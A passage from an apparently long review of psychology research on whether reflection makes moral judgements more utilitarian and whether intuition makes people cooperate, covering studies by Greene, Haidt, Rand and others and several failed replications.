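Early results were inconsistent. Bostyn and colleagues list four correlations between the test and utilitarian verdicts: 0.39 among 41 people, 0.15 among 269, 0.00 among 246 and 0.08 among 316. The strongest by far came from the smallest study, and the average weighted by sample size is about 0.09.

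In *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) used eight studies to try to settle whether reflective people give more utilitarian verdicts. They report a total of 4,204 participants, but the samples they list add up to 3,411.

| Studies | People | Measure of reasoning | Link with utilitarian answers |
|---|---|---|---|
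| Two with ordinary dilemmas | 1,236 | Questionnaires, logic problems and the Cognitive Reflection Test | Inconclusive |
| One with brain scans | 50 | Thickness of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Positive |
| Five with process dissociation | 2,125 | The same questionnaires and tests, or a learning game | Positive |

The questionnaires asked, for example, how much people enjoy thinking and how willing they are to consider views they disagree with. People may overrate themselves on such questions, so four of the studies used a game instead. In one version, players choose a spaceship to look for treasure. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to another planet 30% of the time. Suppose a ship takes its rare route and the player finds treasure. Someone who repeats whatever worked last time will choose the same ship again, but someone who thinks about how the game works will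 choose the other ship, which is more likely to reach the planet where the treasure was. The game measures the balance between the model-free and model-based learning described in Cushman and Crockett's account of moral judgment.

In the five studies that used process dissociation, almost every measure of reasoning was associated with a higher U, the estimate of concern for outcomes, though only some of these associations were individually significant. On average, the measures were not associated with D, the estimate of aversion to harm. Patil and colleagues conclude that reflective people approve of sacrifices because they care more about the outcome, not because harming someone bothers them less. They call the support from the learning game modest. The brain-scan result adds little, since it comes from 50 people and requires inferring how people reason from the thickness of a brain area.

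The results behind the average for D vary, and about 60% of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance. Byrd and Conway (2019) offer a possible reason in *Not All Who Ponder Count Costs*. They distinguish arithmetic reflection, measured with the bat-and-ball question, from logical reflection, measured with arguments such as "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers". People have to set aside what they know about roses to see that the conclusion, though true, doesn't follow. In two studies, arithmetic reflection predicted only U, while logical reflection predicted both U and D. In *Making sense of morality*, a Florida State University news article, Byrd suggests that deontological thinkers may reflect on what follows from a moral rule while utilitarians reflect on costs and benefits.

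If that is right, reflection itself favours neither side, and it looks utilitarian on the standard test because the test is about numbers. But careful reading could also explain the results for logical reflection. Someone who answers at random will approve of pointless harms as often as useful ones, which lowers U and usually D as well. In a study of 428 people, Gouiran and Cova found that scores on the logic problems correlated at 0.35 with U and 0.25 with D. When they removed everyone who had approved of more than three of the ten pointless harms, the correlation with U fell to 0.24 and the correlation with D disappeared. Some of the people removed may have been callous rather than careless, but either way a minority with unusual answers produced the link with D.

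### Working memory and intelligence

If people must hold a comparison in mind to reach utilitarian verdicts, those with more working memory should reach more of them. Moore, Clark and Kane tested this with matched scenarios in *Who Shalt Not Kill?* (2008). People with higher working memory capacity found certain kinds of killing more appropriate, and their judgments were more consistent. According to Spears and colleagues, the difference appeared in personal dilemmas where the victim would die anyway. Greene's theory does not obviously predict this narrow result, since people should need to override their aversion to personal harm whether or not the victim is doomed.

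Bostyn and colleagues found no link between intelligence and utilitarian judgment. They tested 421 Belgian students with logic problems and 254 North Americans with a vocabulary test. Across all 675, the correlation was −0.02, and the data were about seven times more probable if there was no link than if there was a positive one. If the correlation was the same in all three studies, the 95% interval is about −0.10 to 0.06. The three results differed more than that assumption allows for, so the true range may be wider.

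This makes it unlikely that the Cognitive Reflection Test predicts verdicts just because intelligent people do well on it. Intelligence correlates with the test at 0.42, so even if it correlated with verdicts at 0.06, the top of that interval, it would produce a correlation of only about 0.03 (0.42 × 0.06) between test scores and verdicts. Bostyn and colleagues infer that verdicts depend on the motivation to think rather than the ability. They suggest that motivated people may simply take longer, which gives their initial aversion time to fade. But this distinction is uncertain, because the numeracy test and the logic problems, which predicted utilitarian answers in other studies, measure ability as well as motivation.

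### Sacrificing oneself

Utilitarianism can also require people to sacrifice themselves. Simpson therefore wrote ten pairs of dilemmas about self-sacrifice and analysed the responses with process dissociation. In one dilemma, a driver can avoid hitting five people only by driving off a cliff. In the paired version, the driver would die to save one person older than they are. A person's *self-sacrificial utilitarian* score is how much more often they call refusal unacceptable when the sacrifice does more good than harm. Their *altruism* score measures their tendency to expect the sacrifice in either case.

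The table shows how scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test correlated with these measures and with the ordinary U.

| People | U (harming others) | Self-sacrificial utilitarian score | Altruism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| 268 | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| 696 | 0.24 | 0.09 | −0.06 |

Simpson had found no link with self-sacrifice in an earlier study without process dissociation, and so had expected none here. The two larger studies were preregistered replications. The results are good evidence that reflective people are not just more willing to harm others.

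In the largest study, the average scores imply that people expected the beneficial sacrifice about 70% of the time and the wasteful one about 25% of the time. For someone one standard deviation above average on the reflection test, the correlations imply roughly 70% and 23%. Nearly all of the difference comes from reflective people expecting the wasteful sacrifice less often, so these results do not show that they expect more self-sacrifice. In the dilemmas about harming others, a similar calculation implies that approval of beneficial harm rises from about 64% to 67% with the same increase in reflection score.

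### Permitted or required

Gouiran and Cova suspect that reflective people are often more lenient rather than more utilitarian. Most studies ask whether a sacrifice is acceptable, but a utilitarian should think it is the best option or even a duty. They cite two studies from 2015 in which people who scored high on the reflection test were more likely to find sacrifices permissible but optional (correlations of 0.17 and 0.29), and no more likely to find them required (−0.03 and −0.13).

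Their own study of 455 people found that high scorers were slightly more forgiving of petty wrongs, such as leaving a dog's mess in a park. They were also less likely to condemn people who declined to make large sacrifices for others, such as someone who bought a house instead of giving the money to charity. A strict utilitarian would condemn that choice, but the finding fits the pattern in Simpson's data. However, reflection did not predict verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas in this study, so there was no link between the two that leniency could explain.

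In the later study of 428 people, leniency accounted for a small part of the link between reflection and U. When the researchers asked separately whether each sacrifice was permissible, the best option or a duty, the correlations with the Cognitive Reflection Test were 0.16, 0.12 and 0.08, which fits their view, but the correlations with the logic problems were 0.01, −0.14 and −0.15. Leniency is a plausible rival explanation when a study asks only whether a sacrifice is acceptable. It is less convincing for U, because someone lenient about harm in general would also approve of pointless harms, and the more lenient participants approved of fewer of those.

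### Why the experiments show so little

In Rehren's meta-analysis, encouraging deliberation had almost no effect on verdicts (g = 0.06). This may not conflict with the correlations, because most manipulations probably change people's thinking by much less than reflective and unreflective people differ. If reflection causes utilitarian verdicts, and each step up in reflection has the same effect, then

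expected g = r × s

where r is the correlation between reflection and verdicts, and s is how far the manipulation moves people along the scale of reflection, in standard deviations. Suppose s is 0.5, enough to move an average person past 69% of the population. With the average correlation of 0.09 for ordinary verdicts, the expected effect is about 0.05. With Simpson's average of 0.23 for U, it is about 0.12, and Rehren's pooled effect on U was 0.11. The value of 0.5 is a guess, so the close match proves little, but weak manipulations could explain the whole gap. A critic could reply that Rehren's estimate for verdicts falls to zero or below after correction for publication bias, although a similar bias may have inflated the early correlations.

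Reflective people may instead start with different intuitions. If repeated reasoning becomes intuitive, as De Neys thinks, a habitually reflective person might approve of a sacrifice without deliberating at the time. Gouiran and Cova describe studies by Ward and King in which high scorers on the reflection test were more tolerant of offensive but harmless acts, even when they had to answer quickly. Temperament could also matter. *Individual differences in sensitivity to reward and punishment predict moral judgment* reports that people more sensitive to punishment were less willing to kill one person to save several. That would explain the link between reflection and utilitarian verdicts only if reflective people were also less sensitive to punishment.

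The two-response method could test whether the difference lies in people's intuitions. Suppose reflective people give the utilitarian verdict 55% of the time under pressure and 60% after thinking, while unreflective people give it 45% and 50% of the time. The ten-point gap was there from the start, so deliberation during the task did not create it. If both groups began at 45% and only the reflective group rose to 60%, deliberation would be the better explanation.

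Values and education are harder to rule out. *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike* reports that people who do badly on reflection tests tend to be more religious and more socially conservative, and Simpson cites evidence that religious people have a lower U. A religious upbringing might therefore affect both the test score and the verdict. Studying mathematics or philosophy could do the same. If so, the link should shrink or vanish among people with similar beliefs and schooling. Simpson's correlations remained after an adjustment for gender, but that adjustment did not control for religion or education. Giving verdicts may also affect test scores, since Byrd (2025), in *Reflection-Philosophy Order Effects and Correlations Across Samples*, found that people did better on a reflection test after making decisions about philosophical thought experiments.

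The most direct test would be to randomly assign people to take a long course in reasoning or not, then measure both their reflection and U. If the 0.23 correlation between reflection and U arises entirely because reflection raises U, a course that raised reflection by a full standard deviation should raise U by about 0.23 standard deviations. An experiment with about 300 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. If reflection rose and U did not, differences in intuitions, values or education would more likely explain the correlation.

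## Reading arguments, giving reasons and talking it over

People who have three minutes to think about Footbridge may spend them counting lives, or imagining how they would explain the push to the victim's family. Researchers who vary only thinking time can't tell which. To find out whether what people think about matters, other researchers have given participants arguments to read, asked them for reasons or let them discuss a case together. These experiments also bear on the more basic question of whether reasoning changes moral verdicts at all.

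### Reasons after the fact

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt raised this doubt in 2001 with his *social intuitionist model*. He argued that a moral verdict usually comes to mind as an intuition, and that people then look for reasons to defend it, like a lawyer arguing a case. Haidt thinks people can reason their way out of a weak intuition on their own, but rarely do. He thinks other people change our minds more often, because what they say gives us new intuitions. Greene accepts much of this for deontological verdicts, and has suggested that deontological philosophy is largely an attempt to justify intuitions. But unlike Haidt, he thinks reasoning produces utilitarian verdicts.

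Haidt's main evidence is moral dumbfounding, in which people stand by a judgment they cannot justify. In an unpublished study from 2000, Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy used a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once. Nobody else finds out, no harm comes of it, and both feel closer afterwards. Most people say this was wrong. They may mention birth defects or emotional damage, but the story rules those out. Some people then admit they can't explain their verdict but keep it anyway. If those reasons had produced the verdict, losing them should have weakened it.

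Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, replied that many people don't believe the story. In three studies, participants tended to doubt that the siblings' actions were harmless. Some of their reasons, such as the belief that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself, could not be rebutted by any detail of the story. The researchers could still get these participants to appear dumbfounded, but the participants later took back what they had said. When the researchers accounted for participants' beliefs about harm and norms, the estimated rate of dumbfounding fell to about zero.

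That estimate leaves out everyone who endorsed one of these reasons. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or rationalizations*, object that endorsing a reason doesn't show that it guided the judgment. Someone who has already condemned the siblings may endorse any justification a questionnaire offers. A stricter test would be whether people mention the reason unprompted and apply it to other cases, such as private acts that carry a small risk of harm.

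The siblings' story is also a poor guide to sacrificial dilemmas, because Haidt and his colleagues wrote it to exclude the usual reasons for condemning incest, whereas Footbridge has obvious reasons on both sides. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) gave people pairs of dilemmas that differed in only one factor and asked them to justify any difference in their verdicts. Participants could generally explain that doing harm is worse than allowing it, or that physical contact with the victim makes an act worse. They generally could not cite the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect, although it had influenced their verdicts. Haidt therefore seems to be right about some principles and wrong about others. The result for contact is also some evidence against Greene's claim that people don't notice the influence of personal force, though touching someone and pushing them are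 not quite the same thing.

### Puzzles before dilemmas

In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) ran two experiments to see whether reflection can change a verdict. In the first, 92 people took the Cognitive Reflection Test either before or after judging three high-conflict dilemmas. These were Footbridge, the crying baby and a case in which a submarine captain must shoot a dying crewman so the oxygen lasts for everyone else. The researchers hoped the test's puzzles would make people question their first reaction to the dilemmas too.

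People who took the test first gave the sacrifices an average rating of 3.77 out of 7, compared with 3.25 for the others. Within the group that took it first, those who solved more puzzles also gave higher ratings (a correlation of 0.39). In the other group the correlation was close to zero, which suggests that the puzzles made people more reflective and didn't just identify those who already were.

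Most attempts to replicate the experiment have failed. *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)* (Pereira, 2024) reports a new attempt and summarises three others. Paxton, Bruni and Greene (2014) found the effect again with 17 people and a single dilemma based on *Sophie's Choice*, in which a mother must give up one child or lose both. Attie and Knobe (2017) and Fereday (2019) did not find it. In the table, d is the difference in standard deviations, which is almost the same as g.

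| Study | People | Test first | Dilemmas first | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92 | 3.77 | 3.25 | 0.43 |
| Paxton, Bruni and Greene | 17 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 1.07 |
| Attie and Knobe | 298 | 3.19 | 2.99 | 0.13 |
| Fereday | 84 | 3.54 | 3.66 | −0.08 |
| Pereira | 160 | 2.74 | 2.96 | −0.18 |

Weighted by sample size, the four later studies average 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.21. A small effect is still possible, but not one as large as the original. Attie and Knobe's study was part of a project that Cova, Strickland and colleagues describe in *Estimating the reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*. About 70% of the experiments in that project replicated, so this failure was not typical.

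Pereira used less famous puzzles, such as one about a farmer who has 15 sheep and loses all but eight, because online volunteers may have seen the bat-and-ball question too often for it to make them reflect. The effect still didn't appear, but 63% of participants said they knew puzzles of this kind at least somewhat.

In Pereira's data, the direction of the difference also depended on who was excluded. Before any exclusions, people who took the test first gave slightly higher ratings than the others (2.83 against 2.68). After Pereira removed participants who had solved no puzzles or failed an attention check, the test-first group gave slightly lower ratings. Neither difference was significant. But the original researchers excluded 39% of their participants, and their result only just reached significance, so a different exclusion rule might have changed their conclusion.

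### Strong and weak arguments

In the other 2012 experiment, 142 people from a Harvard participant pool read the story of Julie and Mark, followed by either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved to prevent birth defects, so it was no reason to condemn a couple who had used contraception. The weak argument was that the siblings had added to the amount of love in the world. Some participants then rated the act immediately, while others had to wait two minutes.

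The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only among people who had waited. This result directly challenged Haidt, because it suggested that people could reason their way to a different view of his own example if they had time. The effect was small, accounting for roughly 4% of the variation in ratings.

Herec and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment twice with much larger samples, and registered both studies in advance. The first involved 347 Czech and Slovak students in Brno, who read the story on their phones after a lecture. In a report on this study, Herec, Sýkora and colleagues, in *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, give these average ratings out of 7:

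| Group | Weak argument | Strong argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered at once | 2.37 | 2.52 | 0.15 |
| Waited two minutes | 2.23 | 2.37 | 0.14 |

The strong argument made the same tiny difference with or without the wait. An effect as large as the one in the original study would have made the difference about 1.2 points larger after waiting, but these data are compatible with an increase of about 0.6 points at most. In the second replication, with 717 students, the strong argument was significantly more persuasive, but the effect was very small and again did not depend on waiting.

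Herec and colleagues suggest that their students were less liberal than the Harvard sample and had firmer views about incest. That is plausible, since 35% of them gave the lowest possible rating. Someone who finds an act completely unacceptable is hard to persuade in two minutes. The students also didn't have to spend those minutes thinking about the argument, though the same was true at Harvard. A less controversial topic would be a fairer test. For now, there is no good evidence that people need extra time to appreciate a strong moral argument.

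### Reasons before the verdict

People can also come up with their own reasons, and the timing may matter. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) describes experiments by Stanley and colleagues in which people first decided what to do in a dilemma and then evaluated reasons for their choice, against it, or both. They rarely changed their decision, whichever reasons they considered. Haidt would expect this, but the participants already had a decision to defend when they evaluated the reasons.

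Ng and colleagues therefore told one group to think about reasons that would justify their answers before deciding, and warned them that they would have to explain themselves at the end (experiments covered by PsyPost, January 2025). They told another group to trust their gut reactions, which they would not have to explain. Everyone judged 48 dilemmas, so that the researchers could use the CNI model to estimate sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and preference for inaction (I).

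Any difference between these groups might come from thinking in general rather than thinking about reasons, so the third experiment included a group who had to stop and think about their gut reactions before answering. The participants were American online workers in the first experiment, American students in a laboratory in the second, and British online volunteers in the third.

| Experiment and instruction | People | C | N | I |
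|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, trust intuitions | 83 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 1, think about reasons | 82 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 2, trust intuitions | 128 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 2, think about reasons | 121 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 3, trust intuitions | 164 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 3, think about intuitions | 174 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 3, think about reasons | 165 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Thinking about reasons raised N significantly in all three experiments. It raised C only in the second, and it moved I in opposite directions in the first two. Thinking about intuitions had no significant effect on N, C or I. Time doesn't explain the difference, because all three groups in the last experiment averaged 27 or 28 seconds per dilemma.

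Thinking about reasons has a small effect on behaviour. In the combined data from 917 people, it changed the share of acts that people accepted by about two percentage points in each of the four versions of the dilemmas, always in the direction the norm favoured. In the version that matches a standard sacrificial dilemma, approval was 39% with reasons and 41% without, a difference that could be due to chance. A researcher using only standard dilemmas would have concluded that thinking about reasons has no effect.

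Neither Haidt's theory nor Greene's easily explains this result. If people looked for reasons only after reaching a verdict, telling them to look for reasons first should have changed nothing. If looking for reasons mainly led people to weigh costs and benefits, C should have risen instead of N. Gawronski and Ng suggest that people can compare an act directly with normative standards, without first feeling an aversion to it. Deontological verdicts could then come from deliberation as well as from emotion.

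But the experiments do not show that participants thought about duties, since nobody recorded their thoughts. Ng and colleagues were concerned that asking about them would prompt the intuition group to look for reasons too. Participants who expected to explain themselves may instead have imagined an audience, and people tend to think better of those who respect moral norms. The researchers accept this possibility, and could test it by asking people to think of reasons while assuring them that they will never have to share them. The effect also became much smaller, though it did not disappear, when the researchers left out five scenarios with possible flaws.

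Simpson's participants, by contrast, gave more utilitarian answers when told to rely on reason, perhaps because they associated the word with calculation. People told to think about "reasons that justify your responses" may instead look for something to say to another person. If so, a slight change of wording can affect what people consider.

### Behind a veil of ignorance

In 2019, Karen Huang, Greene and Max Bazerman gave people a method of reasoning, the *veil of ignorance*, instead of leaving them to find their own. It means asking what you would want if you didn't know which of the people affected you would be. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls had used it to ask how society should be organised.

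Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six people at risk in Footbridge has a 5 in 6 chance of surviving if the agent pushes and a 1 in 6 chance if the agent does not. Even a selfish person behind this veil of ignorance has a good reason to want the push.

Huang and her colleagues ran seven experiments, four of them preregistered, with 6,261 people in total. Some participants first said what they would want from behind the veil, and then judged the ordinary version of the same dilemma. They gave more utilitarian answers than people who had not done the exercise, whether the case was a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a policy question about self-driving cars or a real donation to either a more or a less effective charity. Further comparisons indicated that neither anchoring on the first answer, nor thinking about probabilities, nor taking other people's perspective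 in general could explain the effect.

This is much better evidence than the experiments on time alone that thinking can make people more utilitarian. But the exercise favours the utilitarian answer. When people assume an equal chance of being each person, the number of survivors becomes the obvious thing to consider, and how the victim dies gets less attention. Rawls rejected the assumption of equal chances, and he did not think that people behind the veil would choose utilitarianism. A different exercise might have the opposite effect. If people first had to imagine justifying the push to the man on the bridge, they might well become less willing to approve of it.

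### Talking it over

In a discussion, people hear considerations they did not choose, so Haidt would expect them to change their minds more often than when they think alone. In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2022), Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami asked groups of four or five people to judge dilemmas privately, then together, then privately again. The dilemmas were sacrificial or taken from real life, and in each one someone broke a moral rule to benefit more people.

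The groups' joint verdicts were more utilitarian than the verdicts their members gave privately before and after the discussion. An online experiment again found that groups were more utilitarian than individuals, and also found that people were less anxious during and after the discussion.

When members in the face-to-face experiment answered privately again, their verdicts were less utilitarian than the joint ones, so much of the shift was temporary. If arguments for the greater good had convinced them, they should have stuck to the group's view. Keshmirian and her colleagues think being in a group makes it less stressful to approve of breaking a norm. This explanation supports Greene's claim about emotion more than his claim about deliberation. Shared responsibility might also contribute, since no single member has to answer for the group's decision.

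Groups may also differ from individuals because of how they combine opinions. If 60% of people approve of an act, and groups of five always follow the majority, about 68% of groups will approve of it without anyone changing their mind. If only 40% of people approve, the same rule reduces approval to about 32%. The best evidence that discussion moves people towards the greater good would therefore come from dilemmas in which most people initially reject the sacrifice.

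Discussion can also lead to compromise. In another 2019 study, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked people at live events to rate controversial acts and then discuss them in groups of three. Groups that agreed on a rating often included someone confident in a moderate view, and such people had the most influence on the joint rating.

### Content and direction

A single exercise can push moral verdicts in either direction, depending on what it makes people think about. People become more utilitarian when they imagine that they could be anyone affected, and slightly more sensitive to norms when they prepare to justify themselves. Discussion makes verdicts more utilitarian, at least while the group is together. Puzzles without moral content have no reliable effect, and a good argument has very little effect on people who already hold a firm view.

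If people use extra time to think about different things, these effects may largely cancel out, which could help explain why extra time changes verdicts so little on average. Ng and colleagues recommend varying the amount and the content of thought independently. For example, researchers could ask people to reason from behind the veil with and without having to remember a string of digits. If the veil made them equally utilitarian in both conditions, its effect would depend on the idea rather than the effort of thinking it through.

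## Cooperation, giving, honesty and punishment

Researchers use games with real money to test whether thinking makes people more selfish, which sacrificial dilemmas can't show because participants gain or lose nothing by their answers. In the games, participants decide how much of their own money to give up for other people, while researchers rush, distract or slow them using the same methods as in dilemma studies.

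### The public goods game

In the usual version of the public goods game, four strangers each receive 40 pence and decide separately how much to contribute. The experimenter doubles the pot before dividing it equally among all four. They play only once and stay anonymous. A player ends up with

40 − own contribution + (2 × total contributions) / 4

| Players who contribute all 40 pence | Each contributor gets | Each of the others gets |
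|---|---|---|
| Four | 80 | none left |
| Three | 60 | 100 |
| One | 20 | 60 |
| None | no contributors | 40 |

Each penny in the pot becomes two, but only half a penny comes back to the player who gave it. If the other three contribute everything, a player gets 80 pence by doing the same and 100 by keeping the money. If the others contribute nothing, the player gets 20 pence by contributing everything and 40 by keeping it. Contributing everything costs the player 20 pence either way, so a purely selfish player gives nothing. Yet if all four give nothing, they get only 40 pence each, half of what they would get if they all gave everything. In practice, people usually contribute about half their money, and sometimes more.

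### Cooperation as a habit

Rand and his colleagues attribute these contributions to habit. Their *social heuristics hypothesis*, set out in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* (Cone and Rand, 2014), is that people learn rules of thumb that work in daily life and apply them automatically to new situations. Everyday cooperation usually benefits people because they meet again, care about their reputations and can punish cheats. In a one-off game between strangers, they will therefore tend to cooperate at first. If they stop to think, they may notice that nobody can reward or punish them this time, and keep the money.

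This is more specific than the idea that people are generous by nature. Hurrying people should raise contributions only if they have learned in daily life that cooperating benefits them. The effect should also fade among people who have played many such games and learned that what works in daily life doesn't work there.

In 2016, Adam Bear and Rand built an evolutionary model to show how such habits could arise. In the model, agents meet in pairs and choose whether to give up some of their own payoff to benefit their partner. Some encounters are one-off, while in others the partner can return the favour. An agent can either follow the same habit in both kinds of encounter or spend time and effort finding out which kind it is in. More successful agents leave more copies of themselves.

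Suppose that an agent gives up 1 unit when it cooperates, and that partners can return the favour in 80% of encounters. An agent that cooperates by habit benefits from thinking only in the other 20%, where it can keep the unit by refusing to cooperate. Thinking is therefore worth 0.2 units per encounter on average, and the agent should do it only when it uses up less than that.

Two types of agent succeed in the model. Where one-off encounters dominate, the successful agents habitually refuse to cooperate and never deliberate. Where favours are returned often enough, they habitually cooperate but occasionally deliberate, which leads them to exploit one-off partners. Neither type uses deliberation to overcome a selfish habit. But this result depends on the assumption that an agent's success is determined only by its own payoff. Real people may care about fairness, and someone who does could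 deliberate about a one-off game and decide to contribute.

### The 2012 experiments and their replication

Rand, Greene and Nowak tested the hypothesis in 2012, first with online workers and then with students in a laboratory. Half of the participants had to decide within ten seconds of finishing the instructions, and the other half had to think for at least ten seconds (Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester, 2014, *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*). The hurried participants contributed more in both experiments. In another experiment, people first wrote about a time when intuition or careful reasoning had served them well or badly. Those whose story favoured intuition contributed more than those whose story favoured reasoning, but only if they had never taken part in such a study.

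Many of the hurried participants missed the deadline, including 48% of those in the online experiment, and the researchers excluded them from the main analysis. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (Capraro, 2019) recounts the dispute that followed. Tinghög's group argued in 2013 that excluding these participants could bias the results, and found no effect in five experiments that kept everyone. Rand's group replied that their own effect remained when they included everyone.

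Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester also failed to find the effect, even as they brought their procedure closer to the original. In one experiment, some participants played with computers that contributed random amounts. A habit learned from dealing with people should not apply to computers, but the deadline made no reliable difference with either kind of partner. These tests could have missed a modest effect, since most of the groups had fewer than 60 people. Experience could also have hidden the effect, since online workers in one survey had played a median of ten earlier public goods games, but a final experiment with inexperienced participants also found no effect.

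Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered replication report*, coordinated a much larger test, in which 21 laboratories repeated the student experiment according to a plan registered in advance. The table shows how much more the hurried participants contributed, in percentage points of the money they had received.

| Participants included | Original experiment | 21 laboratories |
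|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.6 | −0.37 |
| Only those who met the time limit | 15.31 | 10.37 |

In the replication, 65.9% of the hurried group took longer than ten seconds, while only 7.5% of the other group answered too soon. An *intention-to-treat analysis*, which keeps everyone in their original group, showed almost no difference between the groups. The large difference appeared only when the researchers excluded people who had missed the time limit.

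### How leaving people out creates an effect

Suppose a deadline has no effect on anyone. In each group of 100 people, 34 are naturally quick and contribute 60% of their money, and 66 are slow and contribute 44%. The average contribution is then about 49%, with or without a deadline.

Under the deadline, the 66 slow people answer too late. If the researcher removes them, the 34 who remain contribute 60% on average. In the other group, everyone can wait ten seconds, so all 100 remain and the average is still 49%. The hurried participants now seem to contribute about 11 percentage points more, although the deadline changed nobody's decision. The gap appears because the exclusions removed slow people from only one of two groups that random assignment had made alike.

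People who decide quickly may well contribute more in this game, as they did in Rand, Greene and Nowak's response-time data. In this example, a 16-point gap between quick and slow deciders is enough to produce a false effect about as large as the one in the replication.

Rand has defended the exclusions by arguing that people who missed the deadline had time to deliberate, so including them dilutes the effect of intuition. The concern is reasonable, but dilution should shrink an effect, not eliminate it. If the deadline raised contributions by 10.37 points among the 34% who met it and had no effect on the rest, the difference for the whole group would be about 3.5 points, but the replication found a difference of −0.37.

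### Pooling the cooperation experiments

Rand argued that the wider evidence still supported him. *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016) combined 67 studies with 17,647 participants. It separated *pure cooperation*, which always costs the giver money in a one-off game, from *strategic cooperation*, which may be profitable. For example, someone proposing how to split a sum may make a generous offer only because the other player could reject a low one. The social heuristics hypothesis predicts that deliberation will reduce pure cooperation but not strategic cooperation, and Rand reported that pattern.

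Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues (2020), in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited*, updated the analysis of pure cooperation. They used 82 experiments, including the 21 from the replication, with 29,315 participants in total, and kept participants who had not followed the instructions. The table compares their estimates with Rand's. Positive figures mean people contributed more when the researchers encouraged intuition.

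| Experiments | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rand's 2016 analysis, without people who broke the time limit or other instructions | about 6.1 |
| Rand's 2016 analysis, with everyone | about 4.2 |
| All 82 experiments | 2.2 |
| Six that told people to rely on emotion | 15.5 |
| The other 76 | 1.0 |
| Time pressure only | 0.6 |
| Preregistered experiments only | 0.8 |

The overall effect of 2.2 points is statistically significant, but it depends on six experiments in which people were told to decide with emotion instead of reason. Without them, the effect falls to one point and is no longer significant. The remaining experiments are also much more consistent with one another, as differences beyond chance account for 20% of the variation in their results, compared with 62% in the full set.

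Kvarven and colleagues suspect a demand effect. People told to use their heart may take this as a request to be nice, and people told to use their brain may take it as advice to look after themselves, whereas a ten-second deadline doesn't suggest either choice. The six experiments might instead be the only ones that changed how people decided, but the social heuristics hypothesis doesn't explain why an instruction about emotion should work when deadlines and distractions do not. Emotion may also make people generous for reasons unrelated to habit, such as greater sympathy for the other players.

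In a 2019 reply, Rand blamed weak designs and the omission of some games in which players move in turn. Kvarven's group found that including those games made no difference. If people's failure to follow the instructions were making the effect look smaller, studies in which more people followed them should have found larger effects, but they did not find clearly larger ones.

The remaining effect might still be real. An estimate of one point with a p-value of 0.076 implies a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 2.1 points. The top of that range is less than a penny out of 40 pence. Kvarven's group calculate that a single experiment would need about 50,000 people to have a good chance of detecting a one-point effect.

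### Better tests of time pressure

*Is intuition really cooperative?* (Isler, Maule and Starmer, 2018) reports a study of 935 people in Britain that avoided the argument over exclusions by getting nearly everyone to obey the time limit. Participants practised with the on-screen slider beforehand and learned that they would earn nothing from the game if they broke the limit. About 90% of the hurried group and 93% of the delayed group complied.

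Participants read one of three sets of instructions. With the short instructions from the 2012 study, hurried people contributed 7.4 points more (interval −0.2 to 15.1), which was significant on the researchers' rank-based test. With long, mathematical instructions, the difference was −0.5 points. With an interactive calculator that let people explore the payoffs, it was 4.8 points and not significant. The researchers had expected the long instructions to make everyone reflective and so weaken the deadline's effect.

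They call this the first independent evidence from time pressure that cooperation is intuitive, but the gap between the results for short and long instructions is small enough to be due to chance. Averaged over all three sets, hurried people contributed about 4 points more, with an interval from roughly zero to 8. That range is compatible with an effect as small as the one Kvarven's group found.

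With the short instructions, the deadline had a clear effect only on people who understood that keeping the money was best for themselves and contributing was best for the group. This result does fit Bear and Rand's model closely, because reflection can't make people exploit a game they have misunderstood. Only 43% of those who read the short instructions understood both points, and the long instructions reduced this to 32%. But the earlier 21-laboratory replication found no effect of time pressure among people who understood the game.

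Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021) then ran two larger preregistered experiments, with 3,653 people in total, reported in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*. They compared the usual game with a version in which 40 tokens start in the pot and each player may take out up to ten. The payoffs are the same, since leaving a token in the pot is equivalent to contributing it, but people may find it harder to resist taking than to give.

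With a ten-second deadline, time pressure had no effect in either version. With a five-second deadline, it had no effect on average contributions in the giving version, but in the taking version hurried people left about 6 points less in the pot. That drop supports a rival theory in which people have a selfish impulse and need self-control to cooperate. The only evidence for the social heuristics hypothesis was an unplanned comparison in the giving version, where 4.8% of people who had to wait contributed nothing, compared with 0.8% of those who had to hurry.

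### First and final choices

Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys (2021), in *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*, used the two-response method to find out how many people change their minds, which these averages don't show. In the first of their seven studies, 112 Hungarian students repeatedly chose between two ways of splitting 100 points, worth about a dollar, with a stranger who had no say. For example, they could keep 61 points and give 39, or keep 51 and give 49. They first answered within four seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, and then answered again in their own time.

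| First choice, then final choice | Share of decisions |
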